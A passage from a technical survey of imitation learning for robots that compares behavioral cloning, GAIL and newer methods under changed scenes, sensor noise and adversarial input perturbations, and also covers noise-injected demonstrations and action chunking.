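Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the recorded images, here with added noise, small color changes, shifts of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees. For BC, the shifts and rotations provided almost all of the benefit. They were especially useful in FindDupe, where BC scored 0.94 in the demonstration scene and 0.38 under Jitter without augmentation, and 0.89 and 0.76 with it. A shifted image resembles what the robot would see from a slightly different position, so training on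 it partly prepares the policy for being off course. But the FindDupe score under Layout stayed below 0.1 with or without augmentation, because the robot needs a different route when everything is in a new place.

Augmentation mattered even more for GAIL, but mostly because GAIL often failed to learn the original task without it. Multi-task training, where one network learns all eight tasks and only its last layer is task-specific, mostly didn't help. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the shared network may have used color to tell the tasks apart, which would explain why the network did worse when the colors changed.

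Camera view made a clear difference in MoveToRegion. With the view that moves with the robot, policies tended to turn until the rectangle was straight ahead and then drive forward. That rule works for many positions, and GAIL scored 0.71 under Layout. With a fixed overhead view, GAIL scored 1.00 in the demonstration scene but 0.08 under Layout, and policies often spun in place or got stuck in a corner.

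### Practising from a wider range of starts

In MAGICAL, neither method was trained in the changed scenes. Two later studies did train adversarial methods in changed scenes. They used demonstrations from a narrow range of starting and goal positions, then trained and tested the learner over a wider range.

This doesn't automatically solve the problem for GAIL. Suppose the cart's demonstrations all start at x = 1, but in practice the cart starts at 1 or −1 with equal probability. Any policy then has a weight of at least 0.5 on the state −1, where the expert has none, so exact matching is impossible. The closest match comes from a policy that jumps from −1 across the mark to 1 and copies the expert from there. This reproduces 95% of the expert's weight on every demonstrated pair. The sensible policy, which halves the distance to the mark from either side, is a worse match because it spends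 more time in states the expert never visited.

Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, replaced the expert-or-learner score with an estimate of progress. Their network predicts 0.95 raised to the number of steps left until the goal, so the target is about 0.60 ten steps away and 0.08 fifty steps away. Training alternates between two steps:

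1. Fit the network to these targets on the expert's states and to 0 on the learner's states.
2. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each increase in predicted proximity and a small penalty where five copies of the network disagree.

The method uses no expert actions. On the cart, a reward for progress would favor going straight from −1 to a state near the mark, without first going to the expert's starting point.

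In a grid of four rooms, with demonstrations covering only a quarter of the start and goal positions, goal proximity succeeded nearly 100% of the time, BC about 60% and GAIL about 30%. Lee and colleagues had a simulated robot arm pick up a block, and made the random spread of the block's starting and target positions 1.75 times as wide as in the demonstrations. Goal proximity succeeded about 80% of the time, and BC, the best of the other methods, about 40%. When the arm only had to push the block, goal proximity succeeded more than 90% of the time.

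BC had the expert's actions but did not train from the wider range of starting positions, so comparing it with goal proximity mixes two differences. A cleaner comparison is with an adversarial method that, like goal proximity, used only states and trained under the same conditions. On the picking task, the adversarial method succeeded 1.4% of the time, or 14.6% with a smoother discriminator, while goal proximity succeeded 75.5% of the time in the same experiment.

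The results were less favorable on the other robots. A four-legged ant had to reach a target after starting with its joints out of position. Goal proximity succeeded 35% of the time at the largest disturbance, and BC and GAIL did somewhat better. For a robot hand rotating a block, goal proximity did poorly until Lee and colleagues changed its reward to encourage finishing early. An episode in this task can end early only if the policy succeeds, so part of the improvement came from the form of the reward rather than from what the network had learned from the expert.

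*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that labeling all of the learner's states 0, even those on successful runs, discourages exploration, including of shorter routes to the goal. When the learner starts from a new position, nearly every state it visits is absent from the demonstrations. If the network fitted its targets perfectly, it would predict 0 for all of these states and give no guidance until the learner reached a demonstrated one. The method works because the network generalizes from the expert's states before it has fully learned to predict 0 for the learner's. Lee and colleagues recommend stopping the network's training early for a related reason.

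### A smoother discriminator

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept GAIL's objective but changed the discriminator. Their method, DRAIL, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the random noise added to its input. It adds noise to a state-action pair and predicts that noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner". If the prediction errors are L₊ and L₋, then

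D = 1 / (1 + exp(L₊ − L₋)),

where a high D means "expert". The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to L₋ − L₊. A pair earns a high reward if the model predicts its noise better under the expert label.

On a one-dimensional test problem, GAIL's scores fell abruptly outside the expert's data, while DRAIL's declined gradually. When scores decline gradually, the policy can learn from them which of two unfamiliar actions is closer to the expert's. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) has since adopted the same kind of discriminator for robots that move and handle objects.

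The table shows success rates in percent. For the arm and hand, 1× is the spread of starting and target positions in the demonstrations. For the ant, the number is the amount of noise in the starting pose, and the demonstrations had no such noise. GAIL and DRAIL learned through practice at the noise level shown, while BC and Diffusion Policy learned only from the demonstrations. Diffusion Policy is a form of BC that generates each action by removing noise from a random one.

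| Task and noise | BC | Diffusion Policy | GAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pick, 1× | 47 | 92 | 18 | 98 |
| Arm, pick, 1.25× | 44 | 85 | 9 | 89 |
| Arm, pick, 1.5× | 41 | 80 | 19 | 87 |
| Arm, pick, 1.75× | 34 | 76 | 19 | 50 |
| Arm, pick, 2× | 29 | 77 | 39 | 87 |
| Arm, push, 1× | 96 | 99 | 94 | 98 |
| Arm, push, 1.25× | 89 | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| Arm, push, 1.5× | 82 | 89 | 34 | 96 |
| Arm, push, 1.75× | 71 | 85 | 44 | 96 |
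| Arm, push, 2× | 64 | 79 | 17 | 99 |
| Hand, 1× | 94 | 95 | 73 | 98 |
| Hand, 1.25× | 93 | 93 | 62 | 97 |
| Hand, 1.5× | 91 | 93 | 44 | 94 |
| Hand, 1.75× | 90 | 92 | 60 | 92 |
| Hand, 2× | 85 | 93 | 43 | 93 |
| Ant, 0 | 96 | 95 | 77 | 83 |
| Ant, 0.01 | 65 | 63 | 14 | 40 |
| Ant, 0.03 | 33 | 34 | 22 | 39 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 17 | 21 | 30 | 30 |

BC beats GAIL in 16 of the 19 rows, even though GAIL trained under the test conditions and BC did not. Training under those conditions is evidently not enough if the discriminator gives poor guidance in the new states. GAIL's results also vary a lot between runs. Its 39% average on the picking task at 2× comes from five runs, three of which failed.

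DRAIL had the same access as GAIL and usually did far better, so that gap is due to the discriminator. Its lead over BC is harder to interpret because DRAIL could practise and BC could not. Diffusion Policy, which also had no practice, closes much of the gap between BC and DRAIL on the picking task and beats DRAIL there at 1.75×. It also beats DRAIL on the ant at the two lowest noise levels. For picking, the type of policy network apparently mattered at least as much as whether the learner could practise.

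The ant results also differ between the two studies. At a noise of 0.05, Lee and colleagues found that BC did better than their own method, which scored 35%, while Lai and colleagues measured 17% for BC. Differences in implementation or data can evidently be as large as differences between methods.

### Large cloned policies

The policies in these experiments are small and learn from at most about ten thousand demonstrations. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, are much larger. Most learn primarily by supervised imitation, as BC does. Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

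Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such policies after changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. Changing the arm's initial pose reduced the average success rate from 91% to 31%. π₀ dropped from 94.2% to 6.6%, and even the best policy, UniVLA, dropped from 95.2% to 50.3%. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to imitation, dropped about as much (from 97.5% to 36.7%) as OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation alone (from 97.1% to 37.2%).

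The failures resemble those in MAGICAL. For five of the policies, adding distracting objects made little difference, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, policies still tended to reach for the soup. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorized where objects were. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise attributes scores above 90% on the original tasks largely to "rote memorization".

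Newer policies do much better. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the ABot-M0 policy scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, with no additional training for them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose, 6.5 points above the next-best method, and 87.8% across all the changes. Learning from demonstrations therefore need not make a policy sensitive to the arm's starting pose. Changes of camera viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain harder for ΔWAM.

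## Corrupted observations: random noise and worst-case attacks

If the cart's motor strength changes, the expert's push at x = 1 may no longer be the right one. A faulty sensor leaves the right push at −0.5, but a policy that reads 1.2 will push −0.6. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalizes this observation problem as a Markov decision process with an adversary that replaces the state the policy sees with a nearby one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this problem from changed dynamics.

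A learner can prepare for small sensor errors more easily than for new physics, because demonstrations at b = 1 show how to push at the true position but not how to push at b = 5. If the reading is slightly off, the policy only has to avoid overreacting to the error.

### How far a sensor error can move an action

A policy π is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every two states s and s′,

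|π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ L · |s − s′|.

This is the global version. The local version requires the inequality only for states within some radius of s, so L can be small in one region and large in another. If the sensor reads s + n, where the error n is no larger than ε, then setting s′ = s + n gives

|π(s + n) − π(s)| ≤ L · ε.

The expert's rule on the cart, u = −0.5x, has L = 0.5, so a sensor error of 0.1 changes the push by at most 0.05. The bad rule u = −0.5|x| has the same L, so a policy with a small L can still be wrong. A policy that never pushes has L = 0 and is unaffected by noise, but it is useless. Any policy that matches the expert at both x = 1 and x = 0.5 must have L ≥ 0.5, so forcing L lower makes the policy fit the demonstrations less well.

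The bound covers a single action, but the effect of errors over time depends on their pattern. At b = 1, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 leave the cart's position with a standard deviation of about 0.06, by the formula in the first section. A constant error of 0.1 shifts the cart's resting place by 0.1. Under the rule u = −kx, a constant error n gives x′ = (1 − k)x − kn, so the cart comes to rest at −n for any k between 0 and 2. A less sensitive policy therefore reduces the effect of independent noise but not the shift from a constant error.

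### Smoothing GAIL

Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, tried to make GAIL policies less sensitive to noise by smoothing the discriminator. They subtracted a penalty from the discriminator's objective, equal to a weight times the average of

max |D(s + δ, a) − D(s, a)| over all δ no longer than r.

The average is over the learner's and the expert's pairs. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so the algorithm approximates it with ten gradient steps that increase the change in D, pulling δ back whenever it becomes longer than r. A second version directly penalizes the policy for changes in its action probabilities between s and s + δ.

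The case for smoothing the discriminator is that the policy learns from its output, so a smooth discriminator should produce a smooth policy. Memarian and colleagues proved part of this. Let Q*(s,a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant L, and the effect of a small change in state on later rewards grows by at most a factor C per step. Then the slope of Q* with respect to the state is at most

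√N · L · (1 + γC + (γC)² + …),

where N is the number of state variables. The sum is finite if γC is below 1. On the cart under the expert's policy, C = 0.5, and with γ = 0.9 the sum is about 1.8. On a legged robot, C may well exceed 1, because a small difference in where a foot lands can decide whether the robot falls.

The rest of the argument is informal and can fail in two places. First, the penalty limits the slope of D, but the policy is trained on log D, whose slope is the slope of D divided by D. Where D is 0.01, log D is therefore 100 times as steep as D. Second, a smooth Q* doesn't guarantee a smooth policy. If Q*(x,u) = x·u and the push u must lie between −1 and 1, the best push jumps from −1 to 1 as x crosses zero. GAIL's randomness bonus softens such jumps, but only slightly when its weight λ is small.

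Memarian and colleagues trained policies on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah for 15 million steps, then tested them with zero-mean Gaussian noise added to every state variable, increasing the standard deviation from test to test. They compared their policies with plain GAIL and with "noisy GAIL", which had random noise in its training observations, and reported the returns only as curves. Smoothing the policy directly gave significantly higher returns than both alternatives over a wide range of noise levels on all three robots. Smoothing the discriminator also helped, except on one robot when they measured perturbation size by the largest change in any variable instead of by Euclidean length.

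Only noisy GAIL was trained with noise, so exposure to noise doesn't explain the smoothed policies' advantage over it. Part of that advantage could come from better training in general. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that a version of GAIL that reuses old experience needs a locally Lipschitz reward to perform well even without noise.

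Memarian and colleagues also measured how much each policy's action probabilities changed under small random perturbations, and the policies that changed less did better under noise of similar size. They measured the change with the Jeffreys divergence, which equals d²/σ² for two Gaussian action distributions with the same spread σ and means a distance d apart. A policy can therefore lower its divergence either by responding less to noise or by acting more randomly. They did not test BC, so their experiments don't show whether GAIL is more or less sensitive to noise than BC.

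### Smoothing behavioral cloning

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* applies a similar idea to BC, but limits the network's global Lipschitz constant. This constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If inputs and outputs are measured by their largest absolute entry, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. LipsNet, the paper's method, gives each layer a trainable cap cᵢ and adds λ · max(c₁c₂…c_M − L, 0) to the cloning loss, so the penalty is zero when the product of the caps is at or below the target L.

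The table gives mean returns under perturbations of up to 0.03 on the robots and 0.10 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The number after LipsNet is the target L. SR²L is an earlier method that smooths the policy locally. The action attack is a network trained to find the perturbation that changes the policy's action most. The value attack picks the perturbation that gives the lowest estimated future reward.

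| Task and method | No noise | Random noise | Action attack | Value attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, BC | 3,340 | 2,087 | 889 | 1,949 |
| Hopper, LipsNet-50 | 3,330 | 2,647 | 1,094 | 2,379 |
| Hopper, SR²L | 3,182 | 1,507 | 873 | 2,087 |
| Walker2d, BC | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 4,377 |
| Walker2d, LipsNet-30 | 4,370 | 4,368 | 2,268 | 4,388 |
| Walker2d, SR²L | 4,418 | 4,347 | 1,379 | 4,405 |
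| Humanoid, BC | 5,399 | 5,244 | 2,348 | 5,334 |
| Humanoid, LipsNet-5 | 5,313 | 5,313 | 3,548 | 5,302 |
| Humanoid, SR²L | 5,449 | 5,380 | 2,430 | 5,398 |
| CartPole, BC | 483 | 480 | 195 | 186 |
| CartPole, LipsNet-10 | 473 | 474 | 301 | 207 |
| CartPole, SR²L | 440 | 400 | 235 | 177 |

Random noise does almost no harm to the Walker2d clone, but an attack of the same size cuts its return by two thirds. This is partly because the errors in an attack can add up, while random errors mostly cancel. Walker2d has 17 inputs. If a motor command gives each of them the same weight w, the worst perturbation of size ε changes the command by 17wε. With random signs, the typical change is about 4wε.

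LipsNet reduces the damage and lowers the noise-free return only slightly, but Hopper still loses two thirds of its return under the action attack. LipsNet's target of 50 is loose, because a perturbation of 0.03 can still change a motor command by 1.5, and Hopper's commands only range from −1 to 1. Smaller targets gave more protection, but the policy no longer fitted the expert well when the target was too small.

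The paper also derives a certificate, a guaranteed limit of α · L · ε on how much discounted return any perturbation of size ε can remove. For policies that output action probabilities, α is R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step. For CartPole, L · ε = 10 × 0.1 = 1, so at γ = 0.99 the limit is 10,000R. No policy can earn more than 100R, so this limit guarantees nothing. For deterministic policies, α also includes a bound on how fast the next-state probabilities change. This bound measures distance by total variation, which is at its maximum for any two different next states, so no finite bound exists in a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo. The evidence for LipsNet on these robots is therefore the returns in the table.

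Another drawback of limiting the overall slope is that it weakens a robot's response to its target moving as well as to background clutter, which the robot should ignore. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*. In their simulations, penalties on overall sensitivity often did worse than plain BC.

Their alternative identifies inputs that have little consistent effect across neighboring states. Suppose the cart also has a thermometer whose reading, y, is irrelevant. A clone has learned u = −0.5x + 0.3y around one position and u = −0.5x − 0.3y around a nearby one. The average squared sensitivity is 0.25 to x and 0.09 to y, and the cross terms cancel. The method penalizes only the smallest of these averages, so training pushes the coefficient of y toward zero without penalizing the coefficient of x. On three tasks with a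 real robot arm, the method raised a diffusion policy's average success rate from 18% to 57% with the same demonstrations.

### Training with the noise present

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) compared BC with GAIL under noise. Two simulated robot arms had to fit a part with four holes onto four pegs, with about a millimeter to spare. The highest noise level multiplied the observations and actions by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and also shifted and rotated them at random. With 50 demonstrations, BC's normalized reward fell from 0.36 without noise to −2.43, while GAIL's stayed at 0.43. With 200 demonstrations, BC's reward fell from 0.43 to −0.55.

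GAIL trained in the noisy environment for 128,000 episodes per policy, while BC had no training there. But two other methods that, like BC, learn only from demonstrations did about as well as GAIL. With 50 demonstrations, ACT, a transformer trained by behavioural cloning, scored 0.43 at both noise levels, and Diffusion Policy went from 0.43 to 0.42. Both take in several recent observations and output several actions at once, and adding these features to BC improved its results under noise too. So BC failed here largely because it reacted to one noisy reading at a time. GAIL was also the hardest to tune. When Drolet and colleagues changed each method's settings by 15%, GAIL's average reward without noise dropped to −1.35, compared with 0.30 for ACT and 0.33 for Diffusion Policy.

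Training on noisy readings has a cost that appears only when the policy controls the robot. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained clones on two simulated arm tasks with noise in the recorded object positions. Human demonstrators steer toward the object, so the position of the gripper is itself a clue to where the object is. The clones learned to combine this clue with the sensor reading and gave the reading a weight of

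α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the sensor noise and V is the variance of the error when the policy guesses the object's position from the clue alone. With noise of 12 mm on a nut-assembly task, diffusion policies responded to the reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise. This implies a V of about (6.5 mm)². After measuring V at one noise level, Malili predicted ten sensitivities at other levels with an average error of 0.025.

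A weight of 23% protects less against a faulty sensor than it appears to, because the policy moves the gripper during deployment. The gripper's position then reflects the policy's estimate and is no longer independent evidence. If the sensor is always 10 mm off, then until the gripper touches something, the policy receives the same inputs as if the object were 10 mm from its true place. All 15 policies that passed Malili's competence checks followed a constant offset more closely than α predicted, and 8 followed it fully. Independent noise does less harm because the policy can average it over several readings.

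### Attacks on driving predictions

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares BC and a GAIL-style model using the same data and the same attacks. Both models learned from recordings of real driving at intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and ran on a test car at three crossings. The input is a list of 97 numbers: four for the car's motion, three for the lane, eight for each of the ten nearest road users, and ten that mark which of the ten road-user slots are filled. The output is the car's path over the next 20 steps, about two seconds.

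One BC model is a plain network with two hidden layers, and the other is a transformer. The GAIL-style model uses the same plain network for its policy and adds a discriminator. The single-step attack uses the gradient to move every input by 0.05 in the direction that increases the prediction error. The iterated attack takes ten steps of 0.01, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping every input within 0.05 of its true value. The table gives the average error along the path and the error at its last point, both in meters.

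| Crossing and attack | BC, plain network | BC, transformer | GAIL-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| 2, none | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| 3, none | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| 1, single-step | 1.13 / 1.90 | 1.10 / 1.89 | 1.12 / 1.92 |
| 2, single-step | 1.15 / 1.92 | 1.14 / 1.93 | 1.52 / 2.95 |
| 3, single-step | 1.11 / 1.90 | 1.11 / 1.91 | 1.13 / 1.92 |
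| 1, iterated | 3.24 / 5.30 | 3.71 / 6.80 | 3.60 / 5.85 |
| 2, iterated | 3.90 / 7.99 | 3.28 / 5.36 | 3.90 / 7.97 |
| 3, iterated | 3.61 / 5.88 | 3.73 / 6.81 | 3.24 / 5.27 |

All three models are accurate until they are attacked, and then they make large errors. Mohan and colleagues write that the plain BC network degrades most under the iterated attack, but their results don't support a ranking. Each model has the lowest final error at one of the three crossings, and the average across crossings is 6.39 m for the plain network, 6.32 m for the transformer and 6.36 m for the GAIL-style model. Under the single-step attack, the GAIL-style model is worse at the second crossing and about equal elsewhere.

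These results are weak evidence about GAIL as Ho and Ermon defined it, because the GAIL-style model was trained offline, with a supervised loss on the recorded paths plus a term from the discriminator. It never acted in the environment during training, so it could not learn from the consequences of its own errors. It is closer to behavioural cloning with an extra loss term, and it is not surprising that the two fail in similar ways.

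The size of the attack is also hard to interpret because the inputs have different units. A change of 0.05 shifts another car's position by only 5 cm. If lane curvature is measured per meter, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that followed this bend at 10 m/s for two seconds would end up nearly 10 m from where it would have been on the straight road. So a model that responded sensibly to the false curvature could make errors as large as those in the table. The attack also changes the numbers that mark filled places, for example from 1 to 0.95, a value that a working perception system would never output. Mohan and colleagues plan to attack one group of inputs at a time, which would show how much of the error comes from curvature.

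None of the predictions steered the car. In closed loop, a car makes a new prediction many times a second, and the next one might correct a bad path or make it worse. The experiment measures prediction errors during live driving, but not how often an attacked car would leave its lane.

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of cloned policy, including plain BC and Diffusion Policy. Most were highly vulnerable. Perturbations computed for one kind of policy also worked against others, so an attacker may not need access to the target model's gradients.

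One defense is to attack the learner during training. In *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues alternated between training an agent on perturbed observations and training an adversary to choose the perturbations. On several simulated control tasks, the agent was more robust to sensor and physical attacks than agents trained with other imitation methods. But unlike standard BC and GAIL, the method used an expert who was available throughout training, so part of the agent's advantage may come from the expert's extra answers.

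## Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose: noise injection for behavioral cloning

A competent expert rarely gets into trouble, so its demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. On the cart from the first section, demonstrations that start at x = 1 never cross the mark, so they cannot rule out the bad policy u = −0.5|x|. If this is the main reason cloned policies are fragile, better demonstrations should fix the problem without the learner having to practise in the environment, as it does in GAIL.

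An experimenter can get better recordings by disturbing the expert. Suppose the experimenter adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each push but records the push the expert intended. From x = 0.125, the intended push would take the cart to 0.0625, but the error carries it past the mark about 27% of the time. The expert then pushes it back, which adds pairs such as (−0.1, 0.05) to the data. The bad rule gives −0.05 at that position, so it no longer fits the data.

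### DART

The noise has to be the right size. Too little adds nothing, and too much takes the expert into states that the finished policy will never visit. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit the noise to the errors that the clone itself makes. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Record several demonstrations, adding Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the expert's actions and storing the intended ones.
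2. Train a clone π̂ on all the recordings so far.
3. Average (π̂(x) − π\*(x))(π̂(x) − π\*(x))ᵀ over the recorded states, where π\* is the expert. The result, Σ̂, describes the size and direction of the clone's errors.
4. Set Σ = α · Σ̂ / (T · tr Σ̂), where T is the number of steps, tr Σ̂ is the total variance over all motors, and α is a guess at the finished clone's total squared error.

Suppose the clone's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on one motor and 0.1 on another, so the variances are 0.04 and 0.01. If the experimenter expects the squared error to triple when the clone is in control, the noise has variances of 0.12 and 0.03, or standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.17.

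The justification for injecting noise is a bound on covariate shift. If the action error is at most 1 per step, the clone's total error over T steps on the disturbed demonstrations differs from its total error on its own runs by at most T · √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone's runs to the disturbed expert's. Step 3 reduces this divergence by making the expert's noisy actions more like the clone's. We can't use the bound to tell how much the noise helps, because without noise the bound is infinite as soon as the clone makes any error. Laskey and colleagues point out that noise doesn't help when the clone can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

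"DART: Noise Injection for Robust Imitation Learning" compares its method, DART, with plain BC and with DAgger, the standard interactive method. DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert which actions it would have taken in the states the policy reached, and retrains on the answers. On four simulated walking robots, DART matched DAgger, while BC fell short on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during recording, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert.

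Four people taught a real Toyota robot to push groceries aside to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Each clone learned from 10 undisturbed demonstrations and 30 more recorded with the method being tested. Plain BC succeeded 49% of the time. DART succeeded 79% of the time when the noise had three times the variance of the clone's errors, and 72% when it had six times the variance. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the larger noise was too much for the demonstrators.

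These tests show that noisy demonstrations help a cloned policy recover from its own errors. That is a good reason to expect it to recover from outside disturbances too, but none of the tests disturbed the trained policy to check.

### How fast a clone's errors can grow

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that cloning can fail badly even on well-behaved systems. Their standard of good behavior is exponential incremental stability. If the same system runs twice, from states x₁ and x₁′ with actions u and u′, there must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

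|xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₁ − x₁′| + C · Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ|uₖ − u′ₖ|, summed over k = 1 to t.

An error may at first grow by a factor of up to C, but then its effect fades. Under the expert's policy, the cart at b = 1 meets this condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The cart is not stable on its own, because without a push it stays wherever an error has left it.

Stability under the expert does not guarantee stability under a clone. Consider two robots whose state is a pair of numbers (p, q) and whose action is a pair (u, v):

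Robot A: p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u and q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

Robot B: p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u and q′ = 0.2q + v

This example is one case of a pair that Simchowitz and colleagues use in their proof. Both robots are stable on their own and under their experts. A's expert uses u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p, and B's uses u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. If every demonstration starts with p = 0, the recordings from the two robots are identical, because both experts choose u = −0.6q, p stays at 0, and q shrinks by 80% per step.

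A linear clone that fits these recordings has the rule u = ap − 0.6q, but the data do not determine a. Each step multiplies any small error in p by a + 1.4 on robot A and by a − 0.9 on robot B. These multipliers differ by 2.3, so for any a, at least one has a size of 1.15 or more. At that rate, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. A clone that never acted would be safe on both robots but would not imitate the expert.

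The full theorem adds a nonlinear part that no learner can fit exactly, so some initial error is unavoidable. Let ε be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states, and H the number of steps. For any learning algorithm that produces smooth policies which choose one action at a time, with no memory and with randomness that does not depend on the state, there is a problem in the family where the final error is at least

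constant · min(1.05ᴴ · ε, cap),

where the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the robot is stable only under the expert, the growth can be 2ᴴ, about a million after 20 steps, and no choice of policy avoids it. Both results also apply to IRL and GAIL-style methods that get no practice. If GAIL avoids this kind of failure, the reason is its practice in the environment and not its objective.

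Better demonstrations avoid the problem. If a disturbance moves p to 0.1, A's expert adds −0.14 to its usual u and B's adds 0.09, so a clone can learn the right a. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a general version for smooth policies and an expert that keeps the system stable. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region, plain BC's final error is at most proportional to

H · (training error + √η),

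where η is the probability that a state is outside the region or near its edge. The robot need not be stable on its own.

### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking means predicting several actions and executing them without looking at the new states in between. It reduces the number of times that a clone can react wrongly to its own errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this is enough if the robot is stable on its own. They compare two quantities:

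- J_demo is the clone's total squared action error on the demonstrations.
- J_traj is the total squared difference between the clone's run and the expert's, in both states and actions, counting at most 1 per step.

If the chunk length ℓ exceeds log K / log(1/ρ), where K depends on C and on how sharply the policy reacts to the state, then J_traj ≤ constant · J_demo, however long the task is. The theorem also assumes that the clone plans each chunk with a model of the robot that it keeps stable, but this model need not be accurate.

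For example, suppose a clone has learned A's policy but controls robot B. If it chooses a new action at every step, an error in p is multiplied by −2.3 each time. If it instead plans 20 actions by simulating robot A, the first action brings p to zero in the simulation, so the plan contains no further corrections. On robot B, that first action makes the error 2.3 times as large, but B's own dynamics then shrink it by roughly 10% per step. After 20 steps, about a third of the original error is left.

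Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated arm that hangs a tool on a frame. The cloned policy commanded positions, and a fast low-level controller tracked them, which should make the arm stable on its own. Executing several actions at a time raised the success rate sharply, up to a point. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

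Other researchers dispute that stability is the main reason chunking helps. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunking mostly compensates for a clone's short memory. Human demonstrators act on what they remember, which a clone that sees only one or two frames cannot do. When the demonstrators were instead experts that react only to the current state, executing one action at a time was usually best. Policies with a long enough memory did not benefit from chunking either. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a third explanation, that actions planned from earlier observations are more accurate because errors have had less time to accumulate.

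Zhang and colleagues used an expert that reacts only to the current state, and chunking still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's clone had too little data, or that discarding the expert's failed runs made the remaining runs depend on the past. Each explanation could be partly right, but only the stability argument predicts the failure on HalfCheetah.

It is also uncertain how often robots meet the stability condition. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured how the resulting deviations changed. Most measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay. On one assembly task, the median growth rate was 0.017 per step, which increases an error by about 50% over the 24 steps measured. These results don't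 refute the theorem, because the definition of stability allows some initial growth, as on robot B. Goyal found that growth was concentrated in the first few steps, so short measurements can exaggerate it. But choosing new actions at every step rarely made the errors shrink either, and Goyal recommends training explicitly on disturbed states.

### Noise in half of the demonstrations

When a robot is stable only under its expert, Zhang and colleagues rely on noise. They record half of the demonstrations normally. In the other half, the robot executes π\*(x) + σz, where z is a random vector no longer than 1, and the recording stores π\*(x). If the dynamics and policies are smooth and σ is below a limit that depends on the system, then

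J_traj ≤ constant · (T/σ²) · J_demo,

where J_demo now covers both halves. With T = 300 and σ = 0.5, the factor T/σ² is 1,200, whereas 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Doubling the noise cuts the factor to a quarter, as long as σ stays below the limit.

The undisturbed half matters because noise can keep the expert away from its usual states. Suppose an expert with many motors always returns to zero in one step. With noise, it nearly always lands roughly σ away. A clone can then match every noisy recording and still behave wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends its time, though one undisturbed demonstration would expose the mistake.

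| Recordings and policy | What must be stable | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, one action at a time | Robot alone and with expert | Can grow like 1.05ᴴ |
| Normal, any policy | Robot with expert | Can grow like 2ᴴ |
| Normal, long enough chunks | Robot alone | At most constant · J_demo |
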